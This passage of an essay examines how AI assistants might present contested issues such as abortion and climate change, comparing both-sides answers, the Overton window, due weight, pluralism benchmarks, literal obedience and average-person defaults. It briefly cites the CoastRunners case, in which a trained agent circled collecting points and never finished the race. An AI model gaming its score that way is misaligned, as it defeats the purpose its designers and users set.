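The argument also rests on a value, that people should judge for themselves. A parent who believes that scripture settles the question of abortion may not want an assistant to give a teenager the best case for the other view.

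### Six choices in every answer

The assistant first has to decide whether a question has more than one side. Mill thought that questions in mathematics have only one, but that questions in natural science have more, because a rival explanation is always possible and someone has to show why it fails. Abortion has more than one side by almost any standard. The evidence on the cause of recent warming is one-sided, but there are many reasonable positions on what governments should do about it.

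Mill's remark about science suggests a good way to answer the climate request, which is to address the doubters' view without treating it as equally well supported. The assistant can say that human activity caused most of the warming, then explain why scientists rejected the doubters' best-known alternative, the sun. Satellites have measured no upward trend in sunlight since the late 1970s that could account for the warming. The upper atmosphere has also cooled while the surface warmed, which fits warming caused by greenhouse gases and not by a brighter sun.

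If an issue has sides, the assistant must decide how many. "Both" implies two, but some people would allow abortion at any stage, others until the fetus could survive outside the womb, others only in the first twelve weeks, others only after rape or to save the woman's life, and others never. An answer that presents only the two extremes leaves out many people's views, but choosing two moderate positions instead would leave out the extremes. Climate policy has even more sides, because someone who supports nuclear power may favour or oppose a carbon tax.

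Presenting both sides also requires deciding which views to include. For example, some people believe that a woman who ends a pregnancy deserves prison, but many prominent opponents of abortion reject that view. Including it in an answer on abortion may make their whole side look harsh, while omitting it hides a view that some people hold.

Order matters as well. In the mediations Cobb and Rifkin studied, whoever spoke first set the terms. If an answer begins with a woman's right to control her body, opponents of abortion seem to want to override a right. If it begins with the life of the fetus, supporters seem to want to permit a killing. An assistant could choose the order at random, which is fair across many conversations, but each user would still see an answer that puts one side first. On climate, "scientists agree, but some people doubt it" leaves a weaker impression of the science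 than "some people doubt it, but scientists agree."

Giving each side equal length can favour the position that is quicker to state. "Killing an innocent human being is wrong" takes seven words, while the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's best-known defence of abortion (1971) needs a paragraph just to set up. She asks readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. In the same space as the opposing claim, her argument would be only half explained. Similarly, "the climate has always changed" is a short claim, but a proper reply has to compare the speed and causes of past changes.

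The last choice is whose formulation to use. The philosopher Don Marquis (1989) argued against abortion without any religious premise, on the ground that killing a fetus deprives it of a future like ours. A secular reader may find this the strongest version, but a Catholic who opposes abortion because life belongs to God could object that it leaves out the main point. Similarly, the most defensible argument from climate sceptics is that future warming will be near the low end of the scientists' range, but people who argue this usually accept that humans are causing the warming.

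### The Overton window as a test of admission

Some researchers would decide which views to include by looking at what a society already debates. The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as open to respectable debate at a given time. Joseph Overton, an American think-tank executive, developed the idea in the 1990s to describe which policies politicians could support without losing elections. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) borrowed the name for Overton pluralism, in which a model's answer gives "the whole spectrum of reasonable responses". A response counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. Other forms of pluralism let users steer a model towards one perspective, or match how common each opinion is.

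The "or" in that definition has awkward results. Doubt about the human role in global warming meets the definition in any country where enough people share it, whatever the evidence. A moral view with good arguments but few supporters may not meet it, because moral arguments rarely rest on evidence.

Using the window this way favours the present range of opinion. An assistant asked in 1820 who should vote in British elections would have listed several views about how much property a man needed to own, and probably none that included women. In 1867 Mill proposed in Parliament that women should have the vote, and lost by 196 votes to 73. The idea got that far because people had argued for it while it was still outside the window. An assistant that presents only views that already have support removes one way for new views to gain it. The window also differs between countries. A near-total ban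 on abortion is a mainstream position in Poland and a marginal one in Sweden, so an assistant that serves both countries has to choose which window to use.

A defender of presenting both sides can point out that any test for which views to include will exclude some, and that an answer with no test would have to include arguments for slavery. Users can also ask about the excluded views, though this is a fair reply only for views they have heard of.

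In practice, the window may reflect the model's range of views rather than society's. *POW* (2025) gave models tasks designed to bring out political positions indirectly. The models rarely expressed extreme authoritarian positions, or positions that favor both free markets and personal liberty. *POW* suggests that the companies may regard these positions as unthinkable. That seems unlikely for the second group, since many American politicians and economists hold such views. A shortage of such views in the training data would also explain the result.

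### False balance

An answer that gives two views similar standing when the evidence heavily favours one misleads readers about the evidence. Critics call this false balance. The standard example comes from *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), which studied how four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. It coded a random sample of 636 articles drawn from 3,543. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. Another 35% mentioned both but stressed the human contribution. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and another 6% mainly cast doubt on it.

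*Journalistic Balancing Act?*, from the American free-market advocacy group CEI, accused the researchers of making a case for censorship. Giving a view less space is very different from banning it, though someone has to decide how much less. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) makes a better objection. The researchers' paper also criticised newspapers for balanced coverage of whether governments should act immediately, and it treated scientists' support for action as a scientific finding. Whether to act immediately does have more than one side, because it depends on what people are willing to pay and for whom. Even so, Inkstain accepts that the analysis of how journalists described the science found significant problems.

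Counting newspaper articles doesn't show what readers took from them. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) tested what people take from expert opinion, using economic questions on which a panel of economists was either nearly unanimous or split. All participants saw how many panel members agreed, disagreed or were uncertain about each question, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments saw less difference between the near-unanimous questions and the split ones, even though they had the tallies in front of them.

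A popular compromise is for an assistant to state that nearly all climate scientists agree and then give each side a paragraph. If Koehler's finding carries over, the dissenting side's paragraph will weaken the impression of agreement that the opening sentence gave readers.

### Weighting views by their sources

Wikipedia's rule of due weight is the best-known remedy. Editors give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, and generally leave out the views of tiny minorities. Support among the public or the editors doesn't count. For example, the article on the Earth doesn't discuss modern believers in a flat Earth, who have their own article.

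The rule works very well for the question of what caused recent warming. Scientific journals overwhelmingly support the view that humans caused it, so the assistant does too. If it mentions public doubt, it presents that doubt as a fact about politics.

The rule assumes that people who disagree about a subject can still agree on which sources are reliable, and that a view's prominence in those sources is some evidence of its merit. These assumptions are reasonable for climate science, because many research groups have checked each other's measurements. For abortion, it isn't even clear which sources to use, since medical journals, law reviews, philosophers and theologians all cover it. If four-fifths of the articles in philosophy journals defended legal abortion, an assistant that followed the rule strictly would give opponents a fifth of the answer. Most opponents would reject that, and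 they could reasonably say that philosophers have no special authority over right and wrong.

Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger objects to the present rule of due weight. In his 2002 draft of the policy, he asked editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" and never to imply that one side is correct. This approach works better than due weight for abortion but worse for climate change, where editors could not imply that the scientists are right unless they first decided that there was no real dispute.

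Wikipedia's editors also argue in public about how much weight to give each view, and anyone can read the argument and join it. An assistant lacks this safeguard because it decides the weights anew in each private conversation. It could at least name the kind of source it relied on, so that a user who distrusts philosophy journals knows to discount the result.

### The Washington Post's test

On 24 June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of how six models answer political questions. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the newspaper asked for 30-word answers with personalisation switched off. A reporter scored whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the versions tested. One of the six, Arya,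 comes from Gab, a right-wing social media platform.

| Model | Only left-leaning | Both | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (behind ChatGPT) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The test was small. Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026) reports more than two dozen questions, and all the percentages fit a total of 30, so the 3% for GPT-5.5 would be a single answer. The 30-word limit on answers also left little room to present both sides, although Gemini managed it. GPT-5.5 might well mention both sides in an answer of normal length. The gap between the two models is too large to put down to chance, but the figures are weaker evidence of how one-sided ChatGPT is in ordinary use.

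Grok gave both positions in only 27% of its answers, about the same share as DeepSeek. The rest were split almost evenly, with 40% on the left and 33% on the right. Mediaite counts Grok among the most balanced models, along with Gemini, but as with the base models, a near-even split between left and right doesn't mean the individual answers are balanced.

The scoring also treats politics as having two sides. Ceren Budak, quoted in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased*, warns that companies' decisions can introduce biases that go beyond party politics. An answer that gives the usual Democratic and Republican positions on health care would count as "both" even if it left out all other positions.

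### Counting more than two sides

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let members of the public determine how many views there are. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person took three of 60 questions and wrote down an opinion on each. They then rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each represented their own perspective, and voted on other participants' statements. Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4. For each question,

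coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found,

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

Participants expressed six viewpoints on a question about gun control. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. The same answer would score about 0.66 on a weighted version that counts people instead of viewpoints.

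Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42, where 1 would mean that every group felt represented. Coverage reached only 0.69 even when the best of the eight answers was used for each viewpoint. On the weighted version, a model that satisfied just the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 did better, with 0.53.

The choice of version changes the scores on the climate policy question, which produced four viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied a group with 80% of the participants, while four other models each satisfied only a group with 5%. All five models scored 0.25 on the ordinary version, but on the weighted version o4-mini scored 0.80 and the others 0.05. Choosing between the versions means deciding whether an answer should give equal weight to every view or to every person, and reasonable people disagree about that.

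These groups can be tiny. With 1,208 people answering three questions each, about 60 people answered each question, so 5% is three people. A question about firing government workers split its participants into 19 groups. People may also feel well represented by an answer just because it agrees with them. On climate policy, the large group was pleased with an o4-mini answer that gave only the case for regulation. A high rating from one group is therefore weak evidence that an answer describes the debate fairly, although an answer can't please several opposed groups by agreeing with all of them.

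Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried an automated version, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted people's ratings on the 15 most political questions. Gemini 3 Pro came last of eleven models, scoring 0.19, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave both sides far more often than any other model in the Post's test. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the versions and answer lengths differ and the predictions are imperfect. Both could also be right, since a sentence for the left and a sentence for the right would satisfy the Post's reporter but might leave most of the groups in a survey feeling that nobody had stated their view.

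A high OvertonScore doesn't guarantee that an answer will seem neutral. Across seven models, those with higher scores tended to seem more slanted to people who compared their answers in an earlier study (the correlation between score and perceived neutrality was −0.41). With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

A more basic objection is that nothing in the formula penalises extra views. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which adapts the measure to statements meant to bridge disagreements between lawmakers, acknowledges that longer texts could inflate it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose reporting a second figure beside coverage:

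validity = generated views that people support / all generated views.

If people hold six views and an answer lists twelve, including those six, its coverage is 1 but its validity is only 0.5. Human raters limit this problem somewhat, because a person whose opinion gets one line in a list of twelve may not give the answer a 4. Automated scoring removes that protection. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to cover more perspectives and scored them automatically. On one such measure, a small Qwen model scored 41.3 after this training, compared with 23.2 when only prompted for a range of views.

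Wu and Bodhwani point out that validity depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. If the only test is whether people hold a view, an answer about recent global warming could include the claim that humans did little to cause it and still get full marks.

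## Following instructions literally

An assistant that presents both sides has to decide which sides to include, and the user may have wanted only one of them. Some people would leave such decisions to the user. They propose that the assistant follow the user's instructions literally, without adding or omitting anything. It would not try to infer what the user really meant or judge whether the request is wise. If a user asks for the case against abortion, the assistant writes it without a warning or a paragraph for the other side, so any values in the answer are the user's own.

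### The case for obedience

People already expect most tools to follow instructions literally. A word processor lets its owner type a love letter or an insult, and nobody accuses its maker of endorsing either. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a similar vision of AI, in which a person continuously directs the system and it only carries out those directions. Users usually know their own lives better than a company does. A company whose assistant adds a paragraph on heart disease to a steak recipe is substituting its own priorities for the user's.

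Obedience should also be predictable, because a user can work out from the request roughly what will come back, and an outsider can check the result against the request. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related point about law in 1958, arguing that rules can regulate behaviour only if their general words have some standard cases in which nobody doubts that they apply.

For people who distrust AI companies, the most important reason for an assistant to follow instructions literally is probably that interpretation gives a company power. An assistant that may act on what it infers users want, rather than on what they say, could treat a request to cancel a subscription as a wish to keep it.

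Following instructions literally would be a neutral baseline if the user's words settled every choice, because a choice that the user made is not a contestable stance. But a baseline is supposed to cover what an assistant does when nobody has told it otherwise, which is where this rule gives the least guidance. For example, a user who asks "Should abortion be legal?" requests a verdict but supplies no values for reaching one. A strictly literal assistant couldn't list the arguments instead, because the user didn't ask for a list.

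### Cutting the grass and cutting the cake

Even a plain order leaves a lot unstated. The American philosopher John Searle compared the orders "cut the grass" and "cut the cake". The verb has the same meaning in both, yet someone who stabs the lawn with a knife or runs a lawnmower over the cake hasn't followed the order. In Searle's other example, a customer who orders steak with fried potatoes assumes, without saying so, that the steak won't arrive encased in concrete or be delivered to their home.

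Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, explains why the customer can't fix this by saying more. There is no definite number of such assumptions to list, and any words added to rule one out depend on assumptions of their own. "Cut the cake into eight equal slices" leaves open whether the slices should be equal in weight or in icing. The linguist Jerrold Katz disagreed, arguing that a speaker could always replace the context with a fully explicit sentence and that people leave things out mainly to be brief. Searle had once defended a similar principle, though Recanati doubts that it fits Searle's later view. The dispute hardly matters for an assistant, since nobody will type the fully explicit sentence even if one exists.

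Searle's argument shows that strictly literal obedience is impossible, but it doesn't show that every gap in an instruction involves a contested value. No reasonable person who orders a steak wants concrete on it, for example, so an assistant can assume this without taking a contestable stance. Gaps of this kind are by far the most common.

### Meaning more than one says

People also often say one thing to convey another. The philosopher Paul Grice called the conveyed meaning an implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, someone asks "Could you close the door?" The question is literally about ability, but the listener closes the door instead of answering "Yes". Grice explained this with his Cooperative Principle. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to contribute something useful to the conversation, so they look for a meaning that would make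 the remark useful.

Amelia Bedelia, the housekeeper in a series of American children's books, interprets instructions without considering their context. When told to change the towels, she cuts them up with scissors. In *Intentions and Truth*, Sadovsky describes two views of her. A literalist accepts her claim that she did what her instructions said. A contextualist thinks she failed to follow the instruction because it had only one reasonable meaning in an ordinary household. If the contextualist is right, an assistant that ignores context is not following instructions literally.

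Grice's approach works well for the door and towel examples, but less well when several meanings would be useful. A user who asks, "Is it normal to regret an abortion?" may want survey results, comfort because she regrets her own, or a reason not to have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists lack of determinacy and clashes between principles among the known problems for theories like Grice's. An assistant that looks beyond the literal words therefore has to choose an interpretation, and the choice could matter a great deal to this user.

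### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers have argued for decades about how far a law's words can settle a case without considering its purpose. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. He concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which judges have to decide using their own judgement.

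Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that purpose matters even in the core. Suppose some local patriots want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule's purpose may have been to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot, and a truck on a pedestal threatens neither. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. A judge going by the words alone would fine the passenger and release the man with the pillow.

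The instruction "no meat" raises the same difficulties for an assistant. Beef is in the core. Fish is in the penumbra, because a Catholic keeping Lent eats it and a vegetarian doesn't. Even ham, which is plainly meat, can fall outside the instruction's purpose, as Fuller's truck does, if the user gave up meat to save money and a neighbour has just given them one.

Flanagan (2010), in *Revisiting the Contribution of Literal Meaning to Legal Meaning*, goes further than most theorists in arguing that literal meaning can never decide what is legally correct. Even so, it can be worth following the words closely. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, sees a deeper disagreement between Hart and Fuller about how formal law should be. Legal systems can differ on this, and so can assistants. A programmer who tells an assistant to delete a particular file wants only that file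 deleted, even if the folder is untidy, while someone planning dinner will accept more initiative. How literal an assistant should be is therefore a choice between predictability and fit with the situation, and the user's words rarely settle it.

### Eight words about dinner

"Plan a week of dinners for my family" has eight words and leaves at least the following choices open.

| Choice left open | One way to fill it | Value it serves | Another way | Value it serves |
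|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many dinners | Seven | Completeness | Five, with two nights free | Flexibility, less wasted food |
| Meat | Chicken or fish most nights | Familiar food | None | The welfare of animals |
| Money | Lentils and frozen vegetables | Thrift | Fresh fish twice | Health |
| Children | The same meal for everyone | Eating together | A plain version for the children | The children's own wishes |
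| Effort | Twenty-minute meals | The cook's free time | Slow cooking from scratch | Craft, control over ingredients |
| Repetition | Cook double and eat it twice | Less work and waste | A new dish every night | Enjoyment |
| Cuisine | Dishes common where the user lives | Tradition | Dishes from several countries | Curiosity |
| Nutrition | No mention of calories | Freedom from nagging | Portions that follow official advice | Health |

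Each way of filling a gap is defensible, but no family can have both at once. The choices also affect each other. Cooking double saves time and money, which makes slow cooking easier to fit in, but making a plain version for the children uses up the time saved.

To fill these gaps well, the assistant needs standards that the user didn't state. A literalist might accept anything that satisfies the words of the request, such as buttered toast for seven nights. That is a plan, it covers a week, and some families do have toast for dinner. Nearly everyone would call it a bad plan, but their reasons, such as nutrition or boredom, don't appear in the request. The toast plan would also serve almost none of the values in the table.

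### How courts fill gaps

Contract law has long faced the same problem. Suppose two companies agree on a sale of timber and forget to say who pays if the ship is late. If it is late and they sue each other, the judge has to decide a question the contract doesn't cover. Dismissing the case would also decide it, because the loss would stay with whoever had already suffered it. The law therefore supplies default rules, which apply unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

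Many lawyers thought the rules that fill gaps in contracts should copy whatever most parties would have wanted, which saves most people the trouble of writing it down. Lawyers call this a majoritarian default. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner (1989) argued that the law should sometimes instead set a penalty default, a term that at least one party would dislike, to push that party to say what it wants before signing. American sales law has examples of both. If a contract omits the price, a court will generally supply a reasonable one, but if it omits the quantity, the court will generally refuse to enforce it. A judge can look up the market price of timber but not how much of it the buyer and seller had in mind.

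Ayres and Gertner read the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale* in the same way. A mill stood idle because its crankshaft had broken, and the carrier taking the shaft to be replaced delivered it late. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect them. Under this rule, a miller with a lot at stake has to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

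An assistant that guesses uses a majoritarian default, planning chicken and pasta because most households would accept them. This approach becomes a separate baseline when an assistant imitates the average person. An assistant that asks "Does anyone have an allergy?" before planning uses a mild penalty default, because the user gets no plan until they answer. Literal obedience works like a harsh penalty default, because users who get toast seven nights in a row will soon learn to write longer requests.

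This is a real argument for literalism, but penalty defaults only work on people who know about them and have something to disclose. The miller knew his mill was idle, but a user who has never thought about how farms treat chickens has no preference to report, and someone writing in a second language may have one and struggle to express it. Ayres and Gertner's reasoning supports a mixed approach, in which the assistant guesses portion sizes but asks about allergies, which only the user knows about.

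The people who write defaults also know little about the people who will live with them. Schwartz and Scott (2020) argue that the drafters of American contract law lacked the local knowledge that efficient rules require. The drafters instead supplied broad standards, which courts can apply only if the contract's other terms reveal what the parties were trying to do. A developer could likewise tell an assistant to plan "reasonable" meals, but the word gives little guidance until the user has said something about the family. The developer does have one advantage over a court, which fills gaps only after the damage is done, because a user can object to a planned meal before the day it is served.

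### When to ask

The title *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* suggests one drawback of long exchanges, but answering even a short question takes the user some time or effort.

That 2025 paper cites earlier research which found that AI systems commonly respond to incomplete requests by hedging, refusing, clarifying or questioning the user. If an assistant asked about all eight choices in the table, and each question took half a minute to read and answer, the user would spend four minutes on questions before seeing any dinner suggestions.

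An assistant therefore needs a rule for when to ask. Let p be the probability that its best guess is wrong, c the cost to the user of a wrong guess, and k the cost of asking. If an answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

p × c > k.

Suppose the assistant measures losses in minutes of the user's time, and asking a question takes half a minute, so k is 0.5. If it has a 40% chance of misjudging how spicy the family likes its food, and a correction takes one minute, guessing loses an average of 0.4 minutes. That is less than k, so it should guess. A serious nut allergy is much less likely, but a wrong guess could kill someone, so it should ask about allergies.

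Whether to include meat is harder to decide. If one user in ten wants no meat and can fix the plan in a minute, guessing wastes only 0.1 minutes on average. But some people think that treating meat as normal slights vegetarians. If they consider that slight as bad as losing more than five minutes of the user's time, then the assistant should ask, according to the formula. The formula also counts only harm to the user and leaves out harm to the chickens. Someone has to choose what c includes, and people can dispute that choice as much as the dinner plan.

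### From instructions to values

Gabriel distinguishes six things a developer could align an AI system with, starting with the user's words and moving progressively further from them. Suppose a user asks for "the cheapest possible dinners this week".

- **Instructions.** The assistant does what the user tells it to do, and plans plain rice for seven nights.
- **Expressed intentions.** It does what the user means, and plans cheap meals that a family would eat. The user can no longer check the result against the words alone.
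- **Revealed preferences.** It does what the user's behaviour suggests they prefer. It includes pizza on Friday because the user always orders one, and so overrides a stated wish to stop.
- **Informed preferences.** It does what the user would want if they were rational and well informed. Neither the user's words nor their habits can now settle what that is, so somebody has to imagine a wiser version of the user.
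- **Interests.** It does what is objectively good for the user, and adds vegetables whether or not they are welcome. The user loses the freedom to choose badly.
- **Values.** It does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this. It might leave out the cheapest eggs because of how the hens live. If society defines the values, the user loses the final say.

Gabriel gives a reason for each move. Following instructions literally leads to the fate of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish. Similarly, when researchers trained an AI system to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the system went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following a person's intentions avoids this kind of error, but a person can intend something foolish or cruel.

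Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to what people want, because many different goals would explain the same actions. A user who orders pizza on Fridays may love it, or may only be exhausted by then. People may also want less because they have had little for years. Better information wouldn't remove cruel aims, since, as Hume pointed out, a perfectly informed person can still want to hurt others. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the main ingredients of well-being, such as health and shelter, but an act that serves a person's interests can still be wrong, as when someone benefits from theft.

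He ends up favouring principles that combine the user's direction with limits. One example is Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm somebody else. Since people disagree about morality, he would look for a fair way to choose the principles instead of searching for the one true moral theory.

Every step fixes a fault in the one before it and gives more power to whoever builds the assistant. For ordinary requests, expressed intentions seem the easiest place to stop. The assistant avoids plain rice, and a user who sees that it has misunderstood can correct it. But users have no intentions about things they never thought about, so those gaps remain.

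### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured what models do with such gaps. They chose three jobs that businesses give to AI systems: advising travellers, explaining computer code and describing products for sale. For each job they collected 20 plausible requirements that at least one of three human reviewers considered important. For example, a travel adviser should warn about the weather. Each main test prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements, and the researchers checked how often the models met each one.

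On average, compliance was 22.6% lower when the prompt left a requirement out, but in 41.1% of cases a model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as weather warnings. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have already learned common formatting rules in post-training. If so, a model that seems to guess what a user wants is often applying its developer's idea of a good answer.

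The results also weaken the claim that obedience is predictable. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, answers to prompts that didn't ask for skimmable text became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Across all the updates tested, large drops in compliance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A user could send the same prompt before and after an update and get a different kind of answer.

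Stating every requirement in the prompt helps, but models follow each one less reliably when there are many. The models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o, or about three missed requirements, and to 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the requirements conflicted, but the models also missed many that did not.

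All of these models are now old, and newer ones probably handle long lists better. Yang and colleagues also point out that the problem is worse for developers, whose prompts have to work for many customers, than for a person who needs one good answer and can try again. But better models won't remove the basic difficulty, because even a model that follows every stated requirement perfectly still has to handle the unstated ones somehow.

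### Discretion inside the company

Companies face the same gap between words and actions when they write principles for their models, because somebody has to apply those principles to particular answers during post-training. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One principle calls for accuracy, another for referring people to experts, and a third for reducing anxiety. An accurate list of possible causes might include a brain tumour, which would conflict with the principle of reducing anxiety.

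To measure how much room this leaves, Buyl and colleagues took the 21 principles that the organisers of an earlier project had supplied to start a public discussion of how AI should behave. They applied them to two datasets of paired answers, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, in which people had marked the better answer in each pair. GPT-4o judged which answer, if either, each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either answer.

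Even when the principles agreed, which should have settled the choice, the human judges chose the other answer in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's data and in 14% to 20% of pairs in the Peking data, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That seems too harsh, because the judges weren't working from these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its judges use their own intuitions. Some of the disagreement may also come from how GPT-4o interpreted the principles. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as expected, since the consensus was based on its own interpretation.

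The researchers used the judges' choices in cases where principles conflicted to work out how highly each judge ranked each principle. They then counted how many pairs of principles each model ranked in the opposite order from the human judges. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4o differed from the human judges on 35.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 36.6% and DeepSeek-V3 on 52.8%. So the same list of principles can support quite different behaviour, depending on who applies it.

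The human judges in Anthropic's data ranked "Be obedient" near the bottom of the 21 principles. This part of the data was about avoiding harm, so it presumably included many requests that a decent person would refuse.

### People who gave no instructions

Many requests affect people other than the user. For example, a restaurant owner might ask for ten bad reviews of a rival restaurant across the street, each in the voice of a different customer. The instruction is clear, and an assistant that follows it adds no values of its own to the text, but it also gives no weight to the livelihood of the rival owner, who isn't the user.

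*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that research has tended to focus on aligning AI with a single human operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also take account of other people's preferences, goals and well-being. An assistant designed to obey instructions literally considers only the user, which is a contestable position on whose interests matter.

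A defender can say that the owner is as responsible for the fake reviews as if he had typed them himself, and that the law should deal with him. This is a fair point about blame, but it is less convincing about effects, because the owner might never have bothered to invent ten customers without help. Most people accept that lawyers also put their clients first, but lawyers work under rules against deceiving the court. The other side in a legal case usually has a lawyer too, while nobody represents the rival restaurant in the owner's conversation.

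Even the dinner request affects other people, because the whole family eats the meals. If a father adds "no special meals for anyone" and his teenage daughter has just become a vegetarian, a literal assistant plans seven dinners with meat as readily as seven without. Many parents would want the assistant to stay out of it, but the daughter would probably disagree.

Sometimes an assistant receives instructions from more than one party. Suppose an airline tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss compensation, and a passenger whose flight left nine hours late asks how to claim it. Both instructions are clear, but the assistant can't follow both. Which one it follows depends on the developer's rules about whose instructions take priority.

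## Imitating an average person

When an instruction leaves something open, an assistant could fill the gap as a typical person would, much as courts fill some gaps in contracts. This baseline extends the method to moral and political questions, so an assistant asked whether abortion should be legal would give a typical person's answer.

### The case for the ordinary person

The people who build AI assistants are mostly well paid and highly educated, and many live in a few expensive cities. If they rely on their own judgement, the views of a small elite reach hundreds of millions of users. An assistant that imitates a typical person doesn't side with any elite. It is also familiar, because most users know roughly what an ordinary neighbour would say and how far to trust it.

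Crowds can be surprisingly accurate. In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter. The English scientist Francis Galton examined 787 of the guesses and found that the middle guess was within 1% of the true weight. Most visitors were wrong, but their errors largely cancelled out.

Imitating an average person works less well when many people make the same mistake. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 46% of American adults said that human activity was the main cause of global warming. That was the most common answer, but an assistant that required a majority would have had no answer to give. A defender of this approach could apply it only to questions of value and use evidence to answer questions of fact, but the assistant would then need to tell the two apart.

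### The reasonable person in law

Courts in many countries judge conduct by asking what a reasonable person would have done. If a driver hits a cyclist, for example, the jury may have to decide whether a reasonable driver would have braked sooner. This seems to provide a legal precedent for using the average person as a standard.

But lawyers disagree about whether the reasonable person is average. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that the general welfare required "a certain average of conduct". The legal scholar Peter Westen objects that "average is not the same as right or appropriate". Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court pointed out that the statistically average American was a working, married, 35-year-old white woman with a high school degree, and that no court should pretend a teenage suspect fits that description.

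In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) tested what ordinary people mean by "reasonable". He asked 48 people for the reasonable amount of 20 things, such as the calories a person eats in a day. Other people had already estimated the average and ideal amounts. In 17 of the 20 cases, the reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal. The same pattern appeared in legal questions. Participants put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks, the ideal at seven and the reasonable at ten. They put the average time allowed for returning a product at four weeks, the ideal at six and the reasonable at five.

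People seem to mix the average with the ideal when they judge what is reasonable, but the proportion varies. The trial delay they considered reasonable was 70% of the way from the average to the ideal, while the reasonable refund period was halfway. The samples were small and came from an online platform, but *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (Tobia, 2026) reports that the research still supports a mixture.

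An assistant modelled on the reasonable person would therefore need an ideal as well as an average, and people disagree about ideals. Tobia's comparison also relies on people's beliefs about the average, which may be wrong.

### Mean, median and majority

A developer who wants an assistant to imitate the average person still has to choose which average to use. Some people cheat on their taxes, and the amount cheated can't be negative, so the mean is above zero. An assistant that recommended the mean would therefore recommend some tax fraud. If most people pay in full, the median (the middle value when the amounts are put in order) is zero.

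The choice also matters for political questions. Suppose we ask five people up to which week of pregnancy abortion should be legal. Two say it should never be legal, which counts as 0, and the others say 12, 24 and 39 weeks.

- The mean is (0 + 0 + 12 + 24 + 39) / 5 = 15 weeks, which nobody proposed.
- The median is 12 weeks, which one person proposed.
- The most common answer is never, which two people gave.

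Three of the five people think abortion should be legal, but each favors a different limit. The other two favor a complete ban, so an assistant that adopts the most common limit will support a ban that most of the group opposes.

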